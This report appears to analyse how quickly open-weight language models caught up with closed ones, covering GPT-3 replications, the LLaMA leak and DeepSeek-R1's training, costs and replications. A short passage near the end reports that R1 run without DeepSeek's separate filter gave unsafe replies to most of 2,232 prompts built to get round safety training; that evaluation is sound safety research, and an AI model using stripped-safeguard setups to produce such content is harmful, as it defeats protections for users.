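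On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by a wide margin and added little or nothing to what the public already had. CAISI scored it at 41.7%, against 80.1% for the closed model Mythos Preview. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that had been available for more than seven weeks when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, scored 43.8%, and the difference between the two open models is well within the margin of error. On the hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 did measurably improve on what was openly available, scoring 39.3% against an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. How many months sooner the public got that improvement depends on when another open model would have reached 39.3%.

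## Open copies of GPT-3 between 2020 and 2023

Benchmark records show when open developers matched a closed model, but rarely why it took them that long. GPT-3 is the best-documented early case because most groups that tried to match it published their methods and the hardware they used. OpenAI described the model in May 2020 and offered it only as a hosted service.

### A student copy of GPT-2

OpenAI had withheld a model once before, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, which it announced in *GPT-2* (2019). It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

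The two Brown University students whose copy Shevlane and Dafoe discuss published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI did, in late August, between the last two stages of OpenAI's GPT-2 release (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*). OpenAI had not released its training text, so the students assembled a substitute, OpenWebText. People were still downloading OpenWebText almost 500,000 times a month in 2023 (Brown University, *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, 2023).

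When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it said it had kept to its original plan although others had released larger models since August. The copy therefore probably didn't change OpenAI's release date, and it made a model of GPT-2's size public a little over two months before OpenAI did.

A copy the same size as the original model is not necessarily as good. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how Connor Leahy, who later co-founded the volunteer research group EleutherAI, trained another 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in about a week on Google's TPU chips. In *Addendum*, he reported that it performed significantly worse than the original, although most technical details were identical.

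### The attempts to equal GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier "dense" model (one that uses all its parameters in every calculation), according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). In a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier writes that GPT-3 spread more slowly than GPT-2 because training it took about a hundred times as much computation and OpenAI did not publish any smaller versions.

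The table lists the main open models that followed. The computation figures for GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM are Epoch AI's. The approximate figures are calculated by a standard rule: six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments processed in training.

| Model | Weights available | Parameters | Training operations | Developer, support and chips | Compared with GPT-3 on tests |
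|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | never | 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 | OpenAI; Nvidia V100s | |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | about 7×10^21 | EleutherAI; Google TPUs | far behind |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | about 1.5×10^22 | EleutherAI; Google TPUs | behind |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | about 6×10^22 | EleutherAI, with the cloud company CoreWeave; 96 Nvidia A100s | behind |
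| OPT-175B | May 2022, on request | 175 billion | 4.3×10^23 | Meta; 992 A100s | close on many tests, probably behind overall |
| YaLM | June 2022 | 100 billion | no figure | Yandex; 800 A100s | no evidence of a match |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.7×10^23 | Hugging Face and French state agencies; 384 A100s | behind |
| GLM-130B | August 2022, by application | 130 billion | about 3×10^23 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI; 768 A100s | probably slightly ahead |
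| LLaMA-13B | February 2023, for approved researchers; leaked within days | 13 billion | about 8×10^22 | Meta; A100s | ahead on most |

Among groups outside large companies, EleutherAI came closest to copying GPT-3. After it published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, CoreWeave lent it the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that searching for good training settings was impractical, so they started from those OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They estimated the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from the values for OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. They also found a coding error too late to restart training, though smaller experiments suggested that it did no harm.

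GPT-NeoX-20B was trained with about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3 and performed worse. Even so, Black and colleagues believed it was the largest dense language model of its type with public weights. They could not use Megatron-11B, another model with public weights, as a fallback because its published code did not work.

Three months later, Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months and temporarily put more than 100 machines out of service. Training also repeatedly became unstable, and the team had to resume from an earlier saved copy with a lower learning rate. The model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks when given no worked examples, but lagged behind on average when given some.

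Meta let anyone download versions of OPT with up to 66 billion parameters but gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers who applied. OPT-175B therefore did not increase the AI capability available to the general public.

Three more large models appeared by August. The Russian company Yandex published YaLM, which *LLMCarbon* (2023) lists at 100 billion parameters. BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer under a grant worth about $3.4 million. *GLM-130B* (2022) acknowledges funding from China's national science foundation and Zhipu.AI, now called Z.ai.

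Among the 2022 models, GLM-130B most plausibly matched GPT-3. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by about nine on BIG-bench-lite, a set of varied tasks. Developers tend to report tests that favor their own model, so the true lead was probably smaller. GLM-130B's developers announced that the weights were public, but people had to fill in an application form to get them.

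### Cottier's study of the delay

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier examined how the ability to build and use models like GPT-3 spread. He spent about 500 hours on the study, mostly in 2022, and looked at nine models in detail, using public sources and interviews or correspondence with about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, predicted text one token at a time and used at least 10^23 operations in training. He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture as the original and scored within 2% of it on the same tests.

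By this standard, it took 23 months for anyone to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. OPT-175B narrowly qualified, scoring about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Cottier later wrote that he probably would not have counted it if he were starting the project again. He also came to regard BLOOM as clearly weaker than GPT-3. As of November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3's publication, he was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

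Other companies could train such models much earlier. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication, but did not describe it publicly for another year. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that companies developed before OPT-175B, and none of the developers had made the weights widely available. Open copies were therefore scarce in 2021 partly because few developers could train such models and partly because those that could were unwilling to publish the weights.

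#### Computation, skill and money

Cottier ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle for everyone outside the leading laboratories, followed by engineering skill. Training text was much cheaper to obtain, and most of the necessary ideas were public.

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
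| All computation, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final training run for a model like GPT-3 became seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because of better chips. OPT-175B used somewhat more operations than GPT-3, but it was trained on A100 chips, which can be up to six times as cost-efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. Training also used less energy. According to *BLOOM* (2022), it took 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM and 324 for OPT-175B, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3.

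Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that a team with about $2 million for computation could have replicated GPT-3 only with the staff and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories, because the budget left almost no room for mistakes. With about $10 million, about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models might have managed it. For a typical project, computation cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81.

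He was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million, working alone or with a university or government. EleutherAI spent almost none of its own money, but the largest model it trained on donated hardware had only 20 billion parameters.

#### What published details and open tools contributed

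OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings, but not its weights or training code. Cottier estimates that knowing all the settings saves a replicator 8% of the total computation (90% interval 1% to 20%). His best guess is that reusing them shortened the GPT-NeoX-20B project by one month (90% interval zero to three months).

Cottier's best guess is that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI, a small group, by two months on GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta, a large company, by two weeks on OPT-175B. The lack of a large enough open dataset and of code to prepare one delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. EleutherAI published its dataset, the Pile, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. Cottier calls this kind of process a "diffusion cascade", in which published code, data and smaller models help others produce the larger model.

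These estimates account for only a few months of the 23-month delay. Meta's project took about 78 days from its start to a trained model, so most of the delay came before Meta began. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the biggest accelerator, ahead of donated computation and open-source training tools. He thinks DeepMind and Google already had the staff and chips but had not realised how useful such a model would be. He estimates that another developer would have taken six months longer (90% interval 1 to 18 months) to make the discovery if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance grows with scale.

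Cottier warns that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low and that he generalises from a few models of one kind. His estimates in weeks are informed guesses, but his ranking of the obstacles is better supported because it also fits the record of who built these models and who paid for the chips.

### LLaMA's limited release and leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). Meta trained these relatively small models on much more text than earlier developers had used. The 13-billion-parameter model processed a trillion fragments of text, about three times as many as GPT-3, but needed about a quarter of GPT-3's training computation because it was so much smaller. Cottier had calculated in 2022 that this approach could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters and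 a third of the computation, and LLaMA-13B came close to his estimate.

LLaMA-13B performed about as well as GPT-3 or slightly better. It scored higher on seven of nine tests of common sense and reading comprehension, and on five of those seven it led by less than four points. The biggest change was that more people could run it. At two bytes each, its weights take up 26 gigabytes, compared with about 350 for BLOOM, and it ran on one V100 chip. LLaMA-65B, which Meta trained in about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, was competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, the best closed models that Touvron and colleagues compared it with.

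Meta planned to give the weights only to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Within days, someone posted a link to download them on the forum 4chan. Vice reported that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its approach. It described the leak as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators complained that Meta's vetting appeared minimal and that the model was now available to anyone without monitoring.

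The leak in practice made LLaMA's weights available to anyone, but it didn't give everyone a licence to use them. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms. Stanford researchers, for example, held back the weights of Alpaca, their fine-tuned version, while they discussed it with Meta. The leak therefore gave the least benefit to people who followed the terms. *Large Language Models* (2024) records that Meta released Llama 2 with Microsoft in July 2023, which gave them a Meta model with a broad licence.

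### How far OPT-175B and LLaMA brought GPT-3's level forward

BLOOM is the natural substitute for OPT-175B. Meta published OPT-175B in early May 2022, and BigScience published BLOOM in mid-July. BLOOM did not depend on Meta's weights, because BigScience had been training it since March. OPT-175B therefore gave approved researchers a model probably somewhat below GPT-3's level about two months earlier than they would otherwise have had one. The gain was three months if only GLM-130B counts as an adequate replacement. Everyone else gained no time, because they could not get OPT-175B.

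LLaMA is harder to judge, because it was several models and the public got them through a leak. Two later releases could have replaced it. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded body in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon-40B in late May 2023. It had started training the model in December 2022, before anyone outside Meta had LLaMA. Llama 2 followed in July, and Meta would probably have developed it even if it had kept the first LLaMA private.

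| Release and level | Who gained access | Next comparable model | Estimated advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, near GPT-3 | approved researchers | BLOOM or GLM-130B | 2 to 3 months |
| OPT-175B, near GPT-3 | general public | not applicable | none |
| LLaMA-13B, about GPT-3 | people who could already obtain and run GLM-130B | GLM-130B, already available | none |
| LLaMA-13B, about GPT-3 | everyone else with suitable hardware | Falcon-40B or Llama 2 | 3 to 4.5 months |
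| LLaMA-65B, above GPT-3 | anyone with suitable hardware | Falcon-40B or Llama 2 | 3 to 4.5 months |

The last row gives the maximum advance, because it concerns the strongest model in the release. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no earlier open model, including GLM-130B, was competitive with Chinchilla or the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, so LLaMA-65B had no existing open substitute. The main uncertainty is whether LLaMA's success encouraged others to publish. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-40B independently, but without LLaMA it might have released the weights later or under stricter terms. In that case, the estimate of 3 months is too short. The release of Llama 2 gives a reasonable upper bound, unless Meta also changed its plans in response to the leak.

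The releases had a larger effect together than individually. Without OPT-175B, approved researchers would have been delayed by two or three months. Without any of the four large models published between May and August 2022, they would have been delayed by almost ten months, until LLaMA. The four models appeared close together partly because they had common causes. A100 chips had made such training affordable, and developers wanted more than a few companies to be able to study large models. Zhang and colleagues give this second cause as a reason for releasing OPT.

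### What the case supports

The two to three years it took for a model comparable to GPT-3 to become available are good evidence that a withheld frontier model can stay out of public reach for a long time. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. A comparable model, GLM-130B, became available on application 26 months later, and one that people could download without applying became available after 33 months, when LLaMA leaked. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020, the public would therefore have had a model of that capability roughly two to three years earlier, assuming that other developers' plans stayed the same. This supports the view that a frontier-class release can greatly raise the capability the public can obtain.

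Each open model that did appear advanced the capability anyone could obtain only a little, because the next one was only weeks or months behind. Their developers were following a two-year-old model with better chips and public instructions. The size of the advance depended mostly on how far the developer was ahead of others willing to publish. OpenAI in 2020 was far ahead of all of them, whereas Meta in 2022 was one of several groups at about the same stage.

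Every group known to have reached GPT-3's scale had the backing of a well-funded company, a state grant or both. EleutherAI had the motivation and much of the skill, but lacked the computing power. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone with enough determination could have copied GPT-3. It also doesn't show that cost alone determined when open copies appeared, because several companies trained comparable models in 2021 and kept them closed.

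The GPT-3 case may not generalise, partly because GPT-3 was an unusually large jump. Open models caught up faster in image generation. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and developers published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model with broadly similar abilities, in August. Cottier attributes the speed partly to cost. Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training computation and used newer chips, and he roughly estimated that it was 36 times cheaper to train.

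### Why open developers now follow faster

The 33-month lag has since shrunk to an average of four months on Epoch AI's general scale, partly because developers no longer need convincing that large language models are worth the expense. DeepMind and Google lost time in 2020 because they had not seen how useful GPT-3 would be, and Meta started its replication more than a year after the GPT-3 paper. Today companies watch each other's releases and usually have their next model in training already. They also have engineers who have trained such models before, and a lack of that experience was the second most important obstacle in Cottier's study.

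More well-funded companies are also willing to publish model weights now. In 2022, the open models came from a volunteer group, a research collaboration, a university partnership and a few companies. Zhipu.AI, which paid for GLM-130B's training, now develops GLM models as Z.ai and competes with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which make open weights part of their business. With more companies publishing, long gaps between comparable releases are less likely, but they could return if several of these companies changed strategy.

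New developers also have a better technical starting point. They can begin with open training code, published recipes and existing open models, and can train on the answers of stronger hosted models. The computation needed for a given capability has fallen steadily. But frontier training runs have become far more expensive since 2020, so these advantages help a company with tens of millions of dollars much more than a group like EleutherAI.

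## DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as a test case

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Because GPT-3 stayed closed, we can measure how long the public waited for an equal open model. R1 was open from the start, so we have to estimate how long the public would otherwise have waited from what other developers were doing at the time.

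If R1 was a small advance, some of those developers should already have been close to the same result without its help, and at least one should have published an equal model within weeks. If R1 was a large advance, it should score far above earlier open models, and the groups that caught up should have needed its weights or its answers. Both predictions can come true, because a model can be far better than anything public and still be only weeks ahead of the next one.

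### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek published two full-size models, R1 and an experimental version called R1-Zero. Each has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them to process each fragment of text. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. The MIT licence allows almost any use.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the training method and compares R1 with other models, including QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model that Alibaba published in November 2024, and DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024. The figures for o1 come from OpenAI.

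| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 50.0% | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 54.5% | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 41.9% | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | no figure | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | no figure | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |

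R1 raised the best open score by about 30 points on the mathematics contest and by 24 points on programming problems. Its gains over V3 were much smaller on general knowledge and on repairing software. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the test.

Memorised answers don't explain R1's mathematics result. R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 contest, whose questions appeared after its training, compared with 80% for o1 and about 22% for V3. But mathematics was R1's strongest subject. On Cloutier and colleagues' reasoning-era composite, R1 trailed OpenAI's first reasoning model by 12.1 points, and open models didn't close that gap until the updated R1 of May 2025.

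DeepSeek did not initially publish everything a rival would need to repeat the work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) lists the training data and the settings for the main training stages among the missing pieces. DeepSeek supplied many of these details in an expanded version of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. Groups that tried to copy R1 in the first months therefore had less to work from than the following account suggests.

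### How the training worked

DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text but had not been trained to answer questions. V3's weights were already public.

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to this base model:

1. At each step, the model received 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science or logic, all with answers that a program could check.
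2. It wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning before the final result.
3. A program compared the result with the known solution, or ran the code on test cases, and gave a reward for correctness. The model earned another reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.
4. DeepSeek adjusted the weights to make the better answers to each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

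After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had not first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, although V3's pre-training text contained a lot of written-out reasoning.

The fourth step uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had already published in 2024. It rates each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the *G* answers in a group earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

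$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

Let ρᵢ be the probability that the updated model gives to answer *i*, divided by the probability that it had under the model that wrote it. Training maximises

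$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

Maximising ρᵢAᵢ makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The clip function limits how much changing the probability of one answer can raise the objective in a single update. The last term penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. PPO, an older standard method, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO compares finished answers instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

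R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in stages. Staff and V3 first rewrote several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a more readable style, and DeepSeek trained the base model on them. DeepSeek then ran a round of reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote solutions to many more problems. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned on the whole set.

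DeepSeek ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, and in the last 400 it also rewarded answers that other models judged helpful or harmless. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, such rewards were feasible only after the earlier stages had made the reasoning stable.

DeepSeek distilled the six small models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6%, not far below R1.

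### What the reported costs include

DeepSeek's report on V3 says the model's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The January paper on R1 gave no cost, but its expanded version does. The V3 report and the expanded R1 paper both assume that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Item | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, final training run | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
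| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for the R1 work | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. It also excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model and approaches that failed. Guo and colleagues tried and abandoned two methods: rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and searching through possible answers as game-playing programs do. Early trials on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement. DeepSeek's figure for V3 likewise excludes research and trial runs, and neither figure covers salaries or chip purchases.

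Still, the R1 work used only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's final run. The two long runs together took about 280 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days. A developer that knew what to do and had a base model as good as V3 could have afforded to follow almost immediately, and V3's own weights were free to download. Cost could therefore have delayed others only briefly, and any longer delay had to come from missing knowledge, data or interest.

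### Kimi k1.5 and other developers close behind

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, four months before R1, and showed that a model could get much better at mathematics and programming by reasoning at length. It released the full o1 in December, but it hid the models' raw reasoning and published no training recipe. Alibaba was also working on models that reason at length by November, when it released QwQ-32B-Preview.

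The best evidence of independent discovery is Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), which reports that the model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and reached the 94th percentile in Codeforces programming contests, about level with o1 and close to R1. Moonshot AI submitted the report on 22 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek released R1. That is far too little time to train a model and write it up, so Moonshot AI must have found its method before R1 appeared.

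The two companies' methods are very similar. Both used reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, and both rejected step-by-step rewards, search and a second model that predicts success. In its updates, Moonshot AI weighted each answer by its reward minus the average reward for that question, which is also the numerator of GRPO's advantage. Both companies began by fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning examples, although DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. The methods differ in less central choices, such as Moonshot AI's penalty for needlessly long answers and its training on images as well as text.

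The two discoveries depended partly on earlier work. Both teams knew o1 existed and could read the 2024 paper on GRPO. DeepSeek may also have had some indirect help from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training text included many answers written by those models, though they say they did not add such text on purpose. But these influences would have helped other developers just as much if DeepSeek had kept R1 private.

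Moonshot AI did not publish the weights of Kimi k1.5, so its success did not raise the public capability floor.

### The attempts to reproduce R1

Within weeks, many groups tried to repeat DeepSeek's results. Some trained models on R1's answers, including the reasoning it writes out before each result. Others applied only DeepSeek's method. A few had begun before R1 or used another model's answers, which makes them useful for comparison. In the table, the figures for Sky-T1, TinyZero, s1 and DAPO come from their developers' announcements, and most of the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

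| Project and size | Date (2025) | What it took from R1 | Data or budget | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1, 32 billion | 10 January | nothing; used answers from QwQ-32B-Preview | under $450 | 43% |
| TinyZero, 3 billion | 24 January | method | under $30 | untested; trained on number puzzles |
| s1, 32 billion | 31 January | nothing; used answers from Google's Gemini | 1,000 examples | 57% |
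| LIMO, 32 billion | February | some of its answers | 817 examples | 57% |
| Open R1, 7 billion | February | weights, to generate answers | 220,000 problems | level with DeepSeek's own 7-billion model |
| Light-R1, 32 billion | March | answers | about 79,000 examples | 73% |
| DAPO, 32 billion | March | method | reinforcement learning only | 52% |
| AM, 32 and 72 billion | by May | answers | 1.4 million examples | 73% and 77% |

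The budgets of a few hundred dollars or less cover only one short training run on top of a Qwen model that Alibaba had already paid to train. None of the cheap projects reproduced R1. Sky-T1 and s1 fine-tuned a Qwen model, and TinyZero taught one to combine given numbers into a target, a much narrower skill than R1's.

The projects that came closest to R1's score all trained on large collections of R1's answers. AM's 32-billion-parameter model matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size, and its 72-billion-parameter model came within about three points of R1. The scores call for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues found that only the Light-R1 and LIMO teams explicitly mentioned checking their training data for test questions. The Light-R1 team reported that several of the other collections contained part of a standard mathematics test.

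Open R1 was the most ambitious attempt to rebuild the whole process. In its *Open R1* update of 10 February 2025, Hugging Face described the aim as reconstructing the training pipeline and data that DeepSeek had not released. It planned to copy the distilled models first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the multi-stage training. Hugging Face ran R1 on 512 of its own H100 chips and reported producing 180,000 worked solutions a day. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the filtered solutions matched the equivalent DeepSeek model within about two weeks of the project's start.

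The later stages took longer. Open R1 completed step one on 26 May, four months after the project started, according to a copy of its news log on Ecosyste.ms. By then it had a set of 350,000 verified solutions and a 7-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, that anyone could reproduce in full. It had also found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 of R1's programming solutions could beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Access to R1 made it quick to copy and even improve on its skill in one subject, but rebuilding the process that had produced R1 was slow, even for a well-equipped team that had the paper.

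### The weights, the answers and the recipe

The most direct comparison between R1's method and its answers comes from DeepSeek's own experiments, in which Guo and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model both ways. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, slightly below QwQ-32B-Preview, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's answers. The distilled version also scored higher on science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming problems (57.2% against 40.2%). At this size, the method alone produced a model roughly as good as the open models available in November 2024, and training on R1's answers produced a much stronger one.

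The comparison has limits. DeepSeek had only tried its own version of the recipe, and DAPO, a modified algorithm from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the score to 52% in March with about half the training steps. Reinforcement learning also worked far better on the much larger V3. A developer that wanted R1's full capability from the recipe alone could have applied it to V3's public weights for roughly $300,000, but would have had to assemble its own training questions and find the right settings.

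Many groups got R1's answers from companies that hosted the model, rather than by running the weights themselves. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only as a hosted service with visible reasoning, much of the distillation could still have gone ahead. Hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI did, or forbidding and blocking large-scale collection would have prevented it. Releasing the weights made access certain, so Hugging Face could generate as many solutions as its chips allowed without the risk of a provider cutting it off.

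The amount of data seems to have mattered more than the choice of teacher model. s1 was trained on 1,000 of Gemini's answers and LIMO on 817 examples partly written by R1, and both scored about 57%. The projects that reached 73% or more used tens of thousands to more than a million examples. The two small projects differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that R1 helped mainly by making good worked solutions plentiful and cheap.

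Publishing the weights also let people run R1 without DeepSeek's separate filtering system, which a downloaded copy does not include. Publishing only the recipe, or offering only a filtered hosted service, would not have given the public the unfiltered model. When Guo and colleagues tested R1 with 2,232 prompts designed to get round safety training, 85.9% of its replies were unsafe without the filter, compared with 4.3% with it.

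The three parts of the release probably brought things forward by different amounts. Moonshot AI described much the same recipe two days later, so the release brought the recipe forward by a matter of days. The nearest substitute for the weights was QwQ-32B, a finished version of Alibaba's preview, which Alibaba published in early March 2025 and presented as comparable to R1. That gives R1 a holding time of about six weeks. If R1 did not affect Alibaba's schedule, it also brought comparable open weights forward by about six weeks.

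The weak point in that estimate is the assumption that Alibaba worked independently of DeepSeek. Alibaba had its own base model and had been working on reasoning since at least November, so it would very likely have published something without R1. But it had six weeks to study DeepSeek's paper and R1's answers, and DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning had needed less than two weeks of computing, so Alibaba had time to use what it learned in its finished model. If it did, an open model equal to R1 might have taken some months longer to appear without R1's release.

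### How reviewers have judged the episode

Early reviewers focused on performance and cost. On 31 January 2025, Epoch AI wrote that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Guo and colleagues report that by 24 January, R1 had tied with o1 for first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, in the ranking that adjusts for differences in style.

In May, Zhang and colleagues concluded that replication studies had reached comparable performance with similar procedures and openly available data. For fine-tuning, this is weaker evidence than it seems that R1's release was only a small advance, because most of that data consisted of R1's own answers. The resulting models are better evidence that R1 was useful than that others could easily have done without it.

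Cloutier and colleagues, writing in August 2026, place R1 in a repeating cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead and others then work out how it did so. The gap at the start of the reasoning era was 12.1 points, about a third of the 35.8-point gap at the start of the previous era, and they credit R1 for the smaller gap. They see much less practical value in it, claiming that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work".

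That claim is too sweeping to be true, but R1's weaknesses make the general point plausible. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and that it was little better than V3 at software engineering, because they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Companies have since paid most for models that write software and use tools. R1 therefore advanced the capability anyone can obtain most in skills with limited commercial use. However, Cloutier and colleagues' objection concerns the value of that advance and does not affect how many months it amounted to.

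### What R1 contributes to each view

Kimi k1.5 is the strongest evidence for the small-advance view. Two companies reached the same result by nearly the same route, one without having seen the other's work. Alibaba was also close and regularly published its work. Releasing the weights gained an estimated six weeks, less than the two to three months that Meta's OPT-175B gained for approved researchers in 2022.

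The large-advance view is right about the size of the step and about other projects' dependence on R1. For those weeks the best open model was some 30 points better at contest mathematics than anything the public had before. The open projects that came closest to it used its answers, and those that used only its method stayed well behind. R1 may also have changed other companies' plans, as DeepSeek's example changed Baidu's. If so, it helped create the steady supply of open models that now makes each release look replaceable. Holding time does not measure that effect, which could matter more than the six weeks.

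R1 is a poor guide to some other releases because its advantage was cheap to copy. The extra training cost about a twentieth as much as the base model's final run, the base model was public, and the idea was already circulating. If a release owed its lead to a pre-training run ten times larger than its rivals could afford, they would have no comparable shortcut, even if its developer described every step.

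## What is added to a model after its release

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 less than a month after publishing V3's weights. Other developers and users also keep improving published models, so the capability anyone can obtain can rise after release day even if nobody publishes a new base model (the product of the main training run). A release may bring forward more capability than the model had when it came out. Whether it also brings capability forward by more months depends on what people could have done with other models in the meantime.

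### The main kinds of enhancement

A post-training enhancement is an improvement that someone makes after the main training run. There are five common kinds:

- Fine-tuning on chosen examples, such as worked solutions, makes the model more likely to produce similar answers.
- Further reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to make R1, rewards successful attempts at tasks whose results can be checked.
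- Tools and agent software connect the model to other programs. A calculator or search engine makes up for what the model does badly. Agent software, also called a harness or scaffolding, splits a long task into steps, runs the model's commands and feeds the results back so that it can correct mistakes.
- Prompting changes only the input. A few solved examples show what kind of answer is wanted, and an instruction to reason step by step makes the model write out intermediate results before it answers.
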